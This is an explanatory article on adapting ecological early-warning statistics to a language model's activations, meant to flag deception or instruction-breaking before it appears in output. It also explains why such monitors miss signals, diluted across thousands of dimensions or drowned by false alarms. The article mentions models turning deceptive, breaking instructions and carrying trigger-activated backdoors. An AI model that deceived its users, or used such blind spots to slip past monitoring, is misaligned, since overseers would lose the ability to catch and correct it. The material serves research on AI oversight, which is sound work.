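# Early warning indicators for shifts in a language model's internal state

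## What would it mean to warn that a model is about to change course?

An early warning indicator is a statistic, computed from a record of a system's behaviour, that changes before the system shifts abruptly into a different pattern of behaviour. Ecologists and climate scientists look for such indicators in lakes, forests and ocean currents. According to Masuda's *Predicting Tipping Points in Complex Systems*, the two most common are the variance of a series of measurements and its lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between the series and itself one step earlier. Both tend to rise as a shift approaches, but people can rarely use them to predict exactly when it will happen.

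A language model also produces a record as it works. For every word it writes, it computes more than a hundred thousand internal numbers, which anyone with access to the model can save. Its output can also change course, as when an accurate answer turns false or the model stops following its instructions partway through a conversation. Johnson and Huo (2026) point out in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* that people easily miss such shifts because the early part of a response can be fluent and correct. The proposal is to compute the ecologists' statistics on the model's internal numbers and step in before the harmful or deceptive part begins.

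### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then repeats the calculation.

The calculation runs through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. The update has two parts, which Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction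 in Large Language Models*, write (in other symbols) as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and its vector at a single token is called an activation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part uses only the current token. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the newest token's activation into a score for each vocabulary entry.

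These records are large. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 1,000-token response from Gaperon therefore yields 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers.

The sampling routine converts scores to probabilities by dividing each score by a number called the temperature, exponentiating the results and rescaling them to sum to one. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the routine picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 81% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

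Chance enters only when the sampling routine draws a token. Given the same text so far, the model computes the same activations, apart from rounding. So when one prompt leads to an honest answer on one run and a false one on the next, the difference must start where the routine drew different tokens.

### Lakes, regimes and basins

A regime shift is an abrupt and lasting change from one pattern of behaviour to another. The standard example is a shallow lake, which Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes as having two self-sustaining states. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and fish stir up the mud, fish eat the grazers, and algae flourish. Farm runoff can add nutrients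 to a clear lake for years with little visible effect, but past some level the plants die off and the lake abruptly turns turbid.

The basin of a lake's clear state is the set of conditions from which the lake tends towards clear water, and the turbid state has its own basin. Some lakes jump repeatedly between the two states with no obvious outside cause, which ecologists call flickering when it precedes a final change. The usual argument for using variance and autocorrelation as warning signs is that a lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances, such as storms, as it nears the edge of its basin. This effect is called critical slowing down.

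Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, dispute even the standard example's value for explaining how levels of chlorophyll-a, a pigment that tracks the amount of algae, change in shallow lakes over long periods.

Applying this picture to a language model means treating "answers honestly" and "answers deceptively" as two basins. Johnson and Huo do roughly this, describing good and bad outputs as basins that compete inside a single simplified attention unit. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) derives a "tipping wall" for a reduced model built only from attention. Which basin the next output comes from depends on which side of the wall the model is on. These derivations cover simplified systems, so they don't show whether the activations of a full-sized model slow down or flicker before its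 output changes.

### Three clocks

Variance and autocorrelation are calculated from a series of measurements ordered by some measure of time. The choice of measure is obvious for a lake, but a language model has at least three, and researchers have used all of them.

The shortest timescale for a change of course is from one layer to the next, within the computation of a single token. Rahman (2025), in *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, measured how sharply the activation at a prompt's last token changes direction between layers, then took the variance of those changes over the middle 80% of the layers. He compared ten ordinary prompts with ten jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks raised the variance by 75% on Qwen2-1.5B but lowered it by 22% on Gemma-2B. With twenty prompts and two small models, this is weak evidence. It is also hard to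 treat layers as moments in time, because a variance taken across most of them mixes three kinds of work. Lombardo and colleagues found, in eight other models, that roughly the first fifth of the layers gathers candidates for the next token, the long middle stretch narrows them down, and the last fifth converts the chosen candidate into a form the final matrix can read.

On the token clock, the series is the activations at one fixed layer as the response grows. This is the closest match to a lake, since the same network runs at every step and each sampled token adds a small random disturbance. But the choice of layer strongly affects the autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, compared activations at increasingly distant positions in ordinary text and found that their similarity fades more slowly in deeper layers. They attribute this to abstract content,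 such as a topic, that persists over long stretches of text. A high autocorrelation may therefore reflect only the depth of the recorded layer.

The slowest timescale is the conversation turn. *From drift to snap*, an exploratory post by a student on the forum LessWrong, recorded activations from Llama-3.1-70B at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of 26 dialogues. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 of them, and 20 of those breaks were sharp, most often around turn 10. A break at turn 10 leaves only one earlier reading, which is too few to show a trend, and a slide lasting three or four turns could fall between two readings and look like a sudden break. *Drift No More* (2025) also works turn by turn, but it measures text. In one of its examples, a smaller Llama model exceeded a word limit on turns 2 and 3, and a reminder on turn 4 brought it back. Word counts can drift gradually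 even if activations jump suddenly, because they are different quantities.

Results about how a model's state changes across layers, tokens or conversation turns do not carry over from one to another. The computation from layer to layer involves no chance, and each layer has its own weights. Each new token adds one random draw. Each new turn adds a message from another person, which may change the model's state much more than any random draw could. Even if variance rises from layer to layer while a model processes a jailbreak, we would have to measure separately whether it rises from token to token before a false sentence.

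### Classifying, detecting and warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that people loosely call "detection". Response classification assigns one label to a finished text. Failure detection raises an alarm while the failure is under way. Early warning raises an alarm before the failure begins, and it is the only one of the three that leaves time to stop or redirect the model before it produces any harmful text.

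Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token summary of a company's accounts. The first 599 tokens are accurate, but at token 600 the summary starts to describe profits that the accounts contradict. Token 600 is the onset, the first point at which the failure is present in the output. A monitor computes a score at every token and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Monitor A first raises an alarm at token 450, and monitor B first raises one at token 700.

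Monitor A has given a warning with a lead time of 150 tokens. (De Negri and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so warnings in their results have negative leads.) Monitor B has detected the failure 100 tokens late, by which time a reader may have seen several false sentences. A classifier that waits until token 1,000 can still keep the summary out of a report, but it can't protect someone who reads the summary as it is generated.

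Lead time is measured back from the onset, so it is only as precise as the onset. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into endless repetition, and they placed the onset at the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible. They note that a later onset would have made every alarm look earlier. The onset of deception is harder to place because a summary can mislead by leaving something out, and an omission has no first token. A positive lead time also doesn't guarantee that the outcome was still open when the alarm went off. The false turn may have become very likely at token 300, well before monitor A's alarm. Token 300 would then be a commitment point, and locating such a point takes a different kind of experiment.

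A monitor can also raise an early alarm simply by raising alarms all the time. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses on which a monitor raises an alarm, so a monitor that does this on 50 of 1,000 harmless summaries has a rate of 5%. De Negri and colleagues fix this rate in advance, choosing the threshold on one set of responses and testing it on another. They also compare every monitor with alarms placed at random. In the invented summary, a single random alarm has a 60% chance of landing before token 600, so the alarm at token 450 proves little by itself. Monitor A would have to do better than chance over many responses.

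The most common score for such systems, AUROC, does not account for timing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each response is scored by the highest value it reaches at any token, two monitors can have the same AUROC even when one raises its alarm much later than the other. De Negri and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately useless rule that fires only on the last token of a response that has hit the length limit. On the model Apertus-8B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.999, but its typical alarm came 3,276 tokens after the response had started looping.

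The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction system, that found an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, for those made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

### The case for an indicator without labels

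The established way to read a property from activations is to train a probe, a small classifier, on examples labelled, say, "honest" and "deceptive". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably has a conditioned reflex and no aim regarding what Alice believes. When a prompt sets up a fictional scenario that encourages lying, it is unclear whether the result is deception or role-play. A probe trained on such cases may have learned to detect the reflex or the role-play instead of deception.

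Variance and autocorrelation appear to avoid the problem, because neither is defined in terms of deception. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that both rise as many different systems approach a critical transition. If the same happened in a language model that was about to become deceptive, these indicators might detect a kind of deception that nobody had named or collected examples of.

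Other label-free methods give the hope some support, though none of it concerns warning. *Rift* (2026) computes a statistic on a model's activations without using honesty labels. In its main tests, the statistic identified the lie in every pair of one honest and one deceptive answer. But the method needs the pair, and on the smallest model it mixed up deception and uncertainty when answers came singly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for unusual hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor set off by a secret trigger, without needing the behaviour to be specified beforehand. The method replaces an unmanageable search over possible triggers with a simple ranking. It is meant to guide a human auditor who inspects a suspect model by hand, not to interrupt a response.

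Even a statistic that needs no training can depend on labels in other ways. Smith and colleagues' complaint about testing applies to it as much as to a probe, because without known cases of deception, no one can check whether the alarms come before deception. Setting a threshold requires at least a set of harmless responses. Someone must also know which way the statistic should move, and Rahman's two models moved in opposite directions. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when the measured quantity does not line up with the direction in which the system is losing stability, stable motion in other directions can mask the rise. An activation has thousands of directions, and the obvious way to find the right one is to compare labelled examples.

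The generality that makes the idea attractive is also a drawback. Models often change course for harmless reasons, such as finishing an explanation and starting to write code, or dropping one line of argument for a better one. If those changes are regime shifts too, an indicator that isn't specific to deception should respond to them just as it does to a lie.

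## Why should variance and autocorrelation rise before a shift?

A ball sits at the bottom of a valley filled with honey. Random knocks push it slightly up the sides, and it slides back without overshooting. If the valley slowly flattens, the ball takes longer to slide back, so it is still off-centre when the next knock arrives. It therefore wanders further from the bottom (higher variance), and its position at one moment better predicts its position at the next (higher autocorrelation). Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, use much the same picture to explain how critical slowing down raises both indicators. The argument depends on assumptions that the algebra makes explicit.

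### From recovery rate to variance and autocorrelation

Let x be the measured quantity and x0 the stable value it returns to. The simplest equation for the ball is

dx = −k(x − x0) dt + s dW.

The first term is recovery. Over a short time dt, x moves back by a fraction k dt of its distance from x0, so k is the recovery rate. The second term is noise. dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt, independent of every earlier step, and s sets the strength of the noise.

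The variance V settles where recovery and noise balance. Recovery multiplies the distance from x0 by (1 − k dt), and so multiplies V by the square of that, which is about (1 − 2k dt). V therefore loses 2kV dt in each short interval, while the noise adds s² dt. The two cancel when 2kV = s², so

V = s²/(2k).

For the autocorrelation, let one unit of time be the gap between measurements. Without noise, the distance from x0 would shrink over that gap by a factor of exp(−k). The noise that arrives in the meantime has no correlation with the current value. The covariance between one measurement and the next is therefore exp(−k) times V, and dividing by V gives

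lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−k).

As k approaches zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

How much the autocorrelation rises depends on the gap between measurements. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, write the autocorrelation as exp(−kΔt), where k is the recovery rate and Δt is the gap. If the gap is very short compared with the recovery time, the autocorrelation is already close to 1 and can barely rise. With Δt = 0.01, a fall in k from 2 to 0.2 lifts it only from 0.980 to 0.998. The rise is also small if recovery is very fast compared with the gap. With Δt = 1, a fall in k from 10 to 5 lifts the autocorrelation from 0.00005 to 0.007. A lake scientist can choose how often to take samples, but on a language model's token clock the gap is at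 least one token, so lag-1 autocorrelation is most useful if disturbances fade over roughly one to a few tokens.

### What makes the recovery rate fall

The standard model of a disappearing stable state is the saddle-node bifurcation, also known as a fold:

dx/dt = m − x².

Here m stands for a condition that changes slowly, such as how much more farm runoff a lake can take. While m is positive, x has two resting points. The one at √m is stable because x falls when it is slightly above √m, where x² exceeds m, and rises when it is slightly below. The one at −√m is unstable, and if x drops below it, x keeps falling. As m shrinks, the two points approach each other. They merge at m = 0, and there is no resting point when m is negative.

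The recovery rate is the steepness with which m − x² falls as x passes the stable point. Its slope is −2x, so at √m the recovery rate is k = 2√m. With s = 1, the two formulas give:

| m | k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

The variance rises tenfold, but most of the rise comes near the threshold. At m = 0.25, three-quarters of the way from m = 1 to the threshold, it has only doubled.

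Setting s = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the derivation assumes small disturbances, and this much noise breaks that assumption as m falls. At m = 0.01 a typical fluctuation would be about 1.6, while the unstable point is only 0.2 away, so x would have escaped long before m got that low. With s = 0.01 the variance still rises tenfold, but a typical fluctuation at m = 0.01 is only 0.016, which is small enough for the formulas to hold.

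It also assumes that the noise stays the same. Variance depends on s as well as k, so it can mislead in either direction. Morr and colleagues simulated the same bifurcation while reducing the noise from 0.2 to 0.06, and the variance drifted down as the system approached its threshold. Growing noise would raise the variance of a stable system. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on s, which is a good reason to want both indicators to rise before believing either.

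The argument for autocorrelation also has a weakness, because it assumes that successive disturbances are independent. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* instead uses noise that is correlated over time. Both indicators still rise towards the threshold, but the autocorrelation is higher throughout. When measurements are strongly correlated, each one adds less new information, so an observer needs a longer record to estimate the variance, even though the variance rises faster.

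### Flickering

A landscape whose height at x is U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 has two valleys, with floors at −1 and 1, and a hill between them that stands 0.25 above the floors. A ball in either valley would stay there without noise, but a run of random knocks in the same direction occasionally carries it over the hill.

Kramers' formula, which Ritchie and Sieber use, gives the typical wait for a crossing as C exp(2H/s²), where H is the height of the hill above the valley floor and C depends on how sharply the floor and the hilltop curve. Because of the exponential, halving the noise strength s from 0.4 to 0.2 in this landscape lengthens the wait from about 100 time units to about 1.2 million. Flickering therefore requires strong noise relative to the height of the hill, whereas the formulas for slowing down assume weak noise.

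Flickering also raises the variance, even if recovery does not slow. If x spends a share p of its time in the new valley, and the valleys are a distance d apart, the jumps add p(1 − p)d² to the variance. With d = 2, they add 0.36 when p is 10%, 1 when p is 50%, and 0.36 when p is 90%. This contribution grows until x spends half its time in the new valley, then shrinks as x settles there.

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reports this in a simulated ecosystem with strong noise and slowly increasing grazing. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000, then declined because visits to the old, healthy state had become rare. The autocorrelation was close to 1 and rose only weakly. Jumps between long stays should produce this pattern, since two consecutive measurements nearly always fall in the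 same valley.

Someone looking only for a steady rise in variance could therefore miss the last stage of flickering. A better approach is to estimate how many valleys the data support. Dakos and colleagues did this by fitting landscapes with different numbers of valleys, and by fitting a model that switches between two sets of rules when x crosses a threshold. They add that these methods are not strictly early warnings, because a flickering system has already been in the other state several times. For a language model, flickering would count as a warning only if the first brief visits to the other state appeared in the activations before they reached the text, or did no harm once they reached it.

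### Estimating a trend from one series

Observers don't see k directly, and they usually have only one series of measurements from which to judge whether the indicators rose over time. Dakos and colleagues described the usual procedure and tried it on another run of their simulated ecosystem, this time with weak noise. Grazing increased over 1,000 steps, and the grazed population collapsed at about step 970.

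They kept the 970 points before the collapse and removed the slow trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the series, because a steady decline in the average would have inflated both indicators. They then calculated the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation in a window of 485 points, half the series, and repeated the calculation as they slid the window forward to the end.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently the resulting values rise. It is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The values 0.30, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. An unbroken rise gives 1. For the autocorrelation of the simulated ecosystem, tau was 0.944.

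Even that number means little without a comparison, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their points, so one odd stretch of data can raise the indicator in hundreds of consecutive windows. Dakos and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model with constant properties to the detrended data and used it to generate 1,000 surrogate series, which resembled the original but were not approaching a shift. At most one in a thousand surrogates had as strong a trend in autocorrelation as the original, but 7.3% had as strong a trend in standard deviation. One of the two classic indicators therefore missed the conventional 5% cut-off, even though the original data were simulated to contain the effect.

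The result also depends on choices made in the analysis. When the smoothing followed the data too closely, it removed most of the fluctuations, and some of the trends in standard deviation turned negative. The first step, keeping the data up to the collapse, requires knowing when the collapse happened. That information isn't available to a live monitor, which also has to wait for its first window to fill. In the invented 1,000-token summary that turns false at token 600, a window half as long as the text before that point would produce its first value at token 300 and a trend only later.

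### Lost stability, chance and speed

Ritchie and Sieber distinguish three causes of an abrupt shift: the current state loses its stability, a random push knocks the system out of a state that is still stable, or conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. The derivation above covers only the first cause, and only when conditions change slowly.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* defines "slowly" by an ordering of timescales. The random knocks must come and go much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than conditions change. The variance then has time to settle at each value of m. Because recovery slows as the threshold approaches, even a gentle change in conditions eventually becomes too fast for the variance to keep up.

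Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested how the speed of a change affects the warning before a shift. They used a metre-long air duct containing an electrically heated mesh. When they raised the heat in small steps, letting the air settle each time, the duct suddenly began to resonate loudly at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage continuously at various rates. Autocorrelation rose well before the resonance began, but variance rose almost at the onset. The warning time shrank as an inverse power of the rate, and they caution that very fast changes may leave too little time to act. Raising the voltage faster also delayed the shift to a higher power. At 120 millivolts per second, the resonance began about 470 watts past the point where the quiet state became unstable.

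Shifts caused by chance pushes are harder to anticipate. If neither the valley nor the noise changes, k and s are constant, so neither indicator should trend. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, predicts no warning before a shift caused by one large shock. Its simulations of shifts driven by strong but constant noise showed no consistent warning either.

Yet variance and autocorrelation can also rise in records of shifts caused by chance. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) simulated thousands of series from two models with constant conditions. One model had two stable states, and the other had only one, so it had no other state to shift to. They selected the series in which x happened to stray very far from its stable value and calculated Kendall's tau for the stretch leading up to that point. In both models,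 tau was skewed towards positive values for both variance and autocorrelation.

Large excursions are rare, but they happen quickly once they start. The average wait for an excursion of size L grows as exp(L²/s²), while the time the climb takes grows only as log(L/s). Going from L = 2s to L = 4s multiplies the wait by more than 160,000 but only doubles the climb time. During the climb, x takes many steps in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and gets unusually far from its stable value, which raises the variance. The warning signal is therefore produced by an excursion already under way. It also appears during excursions that don't end in a shift, and it lasts no longer than the climb.

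*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that testing the indicators only on cases where a sudden change occurred makes false evidence of a warning more likely. A high proportion of shifts can follow a rise in the indicators even if very few rises lead to a shift. A collection containing only transcripts in which a model turned deceptive would have the same defect, so a fair test also needs transcripts in which it did not turn deceptive.

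Lost stability and chance often both contribute to a shift, and the risk can then grow much faster than the warning signs. In the saddle-node model, the hill between x and escape has height (4/3)m^(3/2), while the recovery rate is 2√m. If m falls from 1 to 0.5 with s = 0.5, the formulas above give a variance increase of only 41% and a rise in autocorrelation from 0.14 to 0.24. The typical wait for a chance escape, by Kramers' formula, falls from about 135,000 time units to about 190. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, derive the same two exponents, 1/2 and 3/2, and argue that slow recovery and the risk of escape need separate measurements. A companion paper, *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), compares two settings of a simplified climate model. From one to the other, the recovery time of the warm state roughly doubled and its distance from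 the boundary state halved. The paper treats the first change as evidence about recovery and the second as evidence about escape.

When the speed of a change causes the shift, the valley moves but keeps its shape. Ritchie and Sieber study the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1, where λ rises from 0 to 3. The stable and unstable points move together, always 2 apart, and k at the stable point is always 2. If λ rises slowly, x follows the stable point. If λ rises too fast, x lags so far behind that the unstable point overtakes it, and x escapes even though a stable state existed throughout.

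Both indicators do rise, although that account predicts that neither should. A lagging ball sits partway up the side of the valley, where this valley is flatter than at the bottom. If λ rose at a steady rate v below 1, x would settle into a constant lag and recover from small knocks at the rate 2√(1 − v). Ritchie and Sieber simulated a ramp slightly too slow to cause a shift by itself and added noise, which could then cause one. When the valley was moving fastest, the autocorrelation had only just started to rise and the variance had not noticeably risen. Escape was most likely about 1.5 time units later, so there was a warning, but it came after the fastest change in conditions.

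### In many dimensions, the signal has a direction

So far, x has been a single number. A system with many variables has many recovery rates, each for a particular direction in its state space. As the system approaches a saddle-node bifurcation, only one of those rates falls to zero.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* works out what this does to a measurement taken at an angle θ to the critical direction. If V is the variance along the critical direction and Vₒ the constant variance of the unrelated motion that the measurement also picks up, the measured variance is

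cos²θ · V + sin²θ · Vₒ.

Suppose Vₒ is 0.25 and V rises from 0.25 to 2.5, as in the table. The variance measured along a direction 80 degrees from the critical direction rises only from 0.25 to 0.32. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of one activation in the Gaperon model, cos²θ for a randomly chosen direction averages 1/4,096, so the tenfold rise would appear on average as a rise of about 0.2%. The total variance over all 4,096 dimensions also rises by about 0.2%, because the variance changes along only one direction.

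In theory, V eventually becomes large enough to detect at any angle except exactly 90 degrees. In practice, chance escapes become more frequent near the threshold, so the system may shift before V is detectable. An observer who mistakes the diluted measurement for an undiluted one will also think the threshold is farther away than it is.

At 90 degrees there is no signal at any stage. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found collapses without warning in fairly simple ecological models, and traced the missing signal to the direction in which the system was losing stability. Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024), in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*, simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder. At higher speeds, the flow starts to shed a trail of swirling eddies. They applied an early-warning classifier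 separately at every point, and it detected the coming change in a tapering region downstream. For measurements of horizontal flow, it detected nothing in a narrow strip directly behind the cylinder.

One remedy is to follow the direction that varies most, which principal component analysis finds. This works close to the threshold, where the critical direction dominates, but it can fail earlier. Morr and colleagues simulated predator and prey plankton in increasingly turbulent water. The prey were losing stability but still recovered faster than the predators, so a method that looked for the slowest or most variable direction missed them. It picked out a direction close to the predator population, which always recovered slowly and hardly responded to the turbulence.

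A system with many dimensions also has more states it could shift to. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that slowing down alone does not show which state comes next. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, for instance, have found stable states in which only the northern or only the southern part remains, as well as complete collapse. The same signals can also precede gradual, easily reversed changes.

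### A false alarm with no loss of stability

Chekroun and Lucarini show that the opposite error is possible too. Their theory rests on Ruelle-Pollicott resonances, numbers that describe how quickly the correlations in a noisy or chaotic system die away. They extend the idea of a recovery rate to systems that have no single resting point. In the simplest case, the covariance between a measurement now and the same measurement a time t later is

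A₁ exp(−k₁t) + A₂ exp(−k₂t) + …

The rates k₁, k₂ and so on depend only on the system, while the weights A₁, A₂ and so on also depend on which quantity the observer measures. At t = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the variance is the sum of the weights. It can therefore grow if the weights grow, even when the rates stay the same.

They demonstrate this by simulating two variables whose recovery rates stay fixed at 0.5 and 2.5. They gradually made the first variable's influence on the second a hundred times stronger and weakened the reverse influence by the same factor. Small random movements in the first variable then produced large swings in the second. The second variable's variance rose about 980-fold and its lag-1 autocorrelation rose from 0.991 to 0.9997, although the system was as stable at the end as at the start. In a comparison run where the slower recovery rate fell from 0.5 to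 0.01, the variance rose only 8.7-fold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9981. Ranking the two systems by either indicator would therefore wrongly put the first one closer to a shift.

Chekroun and Lucarini conclude that a warning signal depends jointly on the system's slow mode, the quantity being measured, and how changing conditions act on the system. A two-variable linear example is enough to show that a joint rise in variance and autocorrelation doesn't prove a loss of stability, though it can't show how common such false alarms are.

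Their simulated records also suggest that the cases can be told apart by recording both variables and estimating the recovery rates. The estimated slower rate stayed near 0.5 in the harmless run and fell to about 0.05 in the other. Morr and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which correctly identified the prey in their plankton model. But they used 5,000 measurements per window to estimate the interactions between two variables. For 4,096 variables, the table of interactions has nearly 17 million entries, and a 1,000-token response provides 1,000 measurements of each variable. Anyone applying the method to activations would first have to reduce them to a handful of directions, and a poor choice could discard the direction in which stability is failing.

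## How reliable have these signals been in the fields that have tested them?

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) made the broad case for these indicators. According to *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), it identified patterns that might forecast a sudden change in a wide variety of systems. Until then, predicting a shift had required the right model of the system, which researchers could usually build only after watching the shift happen. A generic indicator would remove the need for such a model. Researchers have since looked for these patterns in yeast, lakes, brains and beehives. The indicators have done much better in experiments designed to cause a shift than in records of systems that researchers had not manipulated.

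### Experiments and the Lake Erhai record

Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory experiments on yeast and on cyanobacteria in which autocorrelation rose as the researchers pushed the populations towards collapse.

These signals have also worked in whole lakes. Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an untouched lake next to it. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before the shift was complete. The food web was already reorganising by then, so whether this was early warning or detection depends on when one considers the shift to have begun. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* covers six experiments in which researchers added nutrients to a whole lake and compared its indicators with those of an undisturbed one. Blooms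 followed in five, and at least one indicator signalled the peak in advance in all but one case. Larger blooms triggered more of the indicators.

Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state*, studied the remains of diatoms, which are single-celled algae, in the sediment of Lake Erhai in China. They concluded that the mix of diatoms shifted abruptly around 2001 after flickering for 10 to 30 years. Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, objected that the result may come more from how Wang and colleagues processed the data than from the diatoms. Wang and colleagues published a reply, and a recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still describes the flickering as a robust warning.

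The experimenters already had good reason to think that their system contained a saddle-node bifurcation, for which theory predicts slowing down. Most users of these indicators would lack that advantage. Boettiger and colleagues collect counterexamples from other kinds of system. In one model, the prey population fluctuates chaotically, and its variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes it out. In another, the prey decline smoothly as predation grows, with no threshold to cross, yet both variance and autocorrelation rise.

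### Lakes, seizures and beehives

The indicators looked less reliable in long-term records of lakes than in the experiments. Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four common indicators on five freshwater ecosystems that had shifted suddenly. Some indicators rose several years before the shift, but they often disagreed with one another, and choosing what to measure required detailed knowledge of each ecosystem.

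O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included records in which no such shift was coming, a comparison that such studies usually lack. They gathered plankton counts from nine lakes and first identified the abrupt changes that looked like the kind theory describes. A change qualified if plankton density jumped both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and if its values fell into two clusters. Only four of the 18 records of total plant or animal plankton met these criteria. The team then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to one of these transitions and 242 that did not.

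For each method, they chose the detrending that worked best on the lakes with transitions, which favored the methods. Even so, the most successful approach, which pooled several plankton groups and added data as it arrived, correctly classified an estimated 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series. The uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The classic procedure of sliding a window along a single series correctly classified only 29% of yearly series.

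In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) did not find the slowing down that several earlier studies had reported before seizures, which had looked like a promising application. They used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures in that time. At each of about 1,650 recording sites, they calculated variance and autocorrelation every 20 seconds, then compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began.

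To find out what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the intervals between each patient's seizures to make 19 sets of false seizure times. A recording site passed only if the indicators separated the real pre-seizure periods better than they separated those in any of the false sets. About one site in seven passed, but at most of those the indicators were lower before a seizure, whereas slowing down would raise them. After further checks, only two or three patients still showed slowing down, at 1–2% of their sites.

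Variance and autocorrelation also rose at times far from any seizure, and much of their variation followed a 24-hour rhythm, which Wilkat and colleagues link to sleeping and waking. An ordinary change of activity can therefore affect them even when no seizure is coming. This weakens the case for using them as seizure alarms, but it doesn't refute the theory, because seizures may start through random disturbances or rapid changes that involve no loss of stability.

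Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied a system in which theory predicts the signal. In three models of a honey bee colony, a rising death rate among foraging bees shrinks the colony until it disappears at a threshold, and recovery slows as the threshold approaches. But when they simulated realistic monitoring, a year of data showed no lasting, statistically significant trend. Detecting a significant trend took about 1,600 days of data, while a colony infested with parasitic mites can collapse within one or two years.

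They then tested the signals on temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by a rise in variance, a rise in autocorrelation, or a fall in mean temperature.

| Trend | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
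|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

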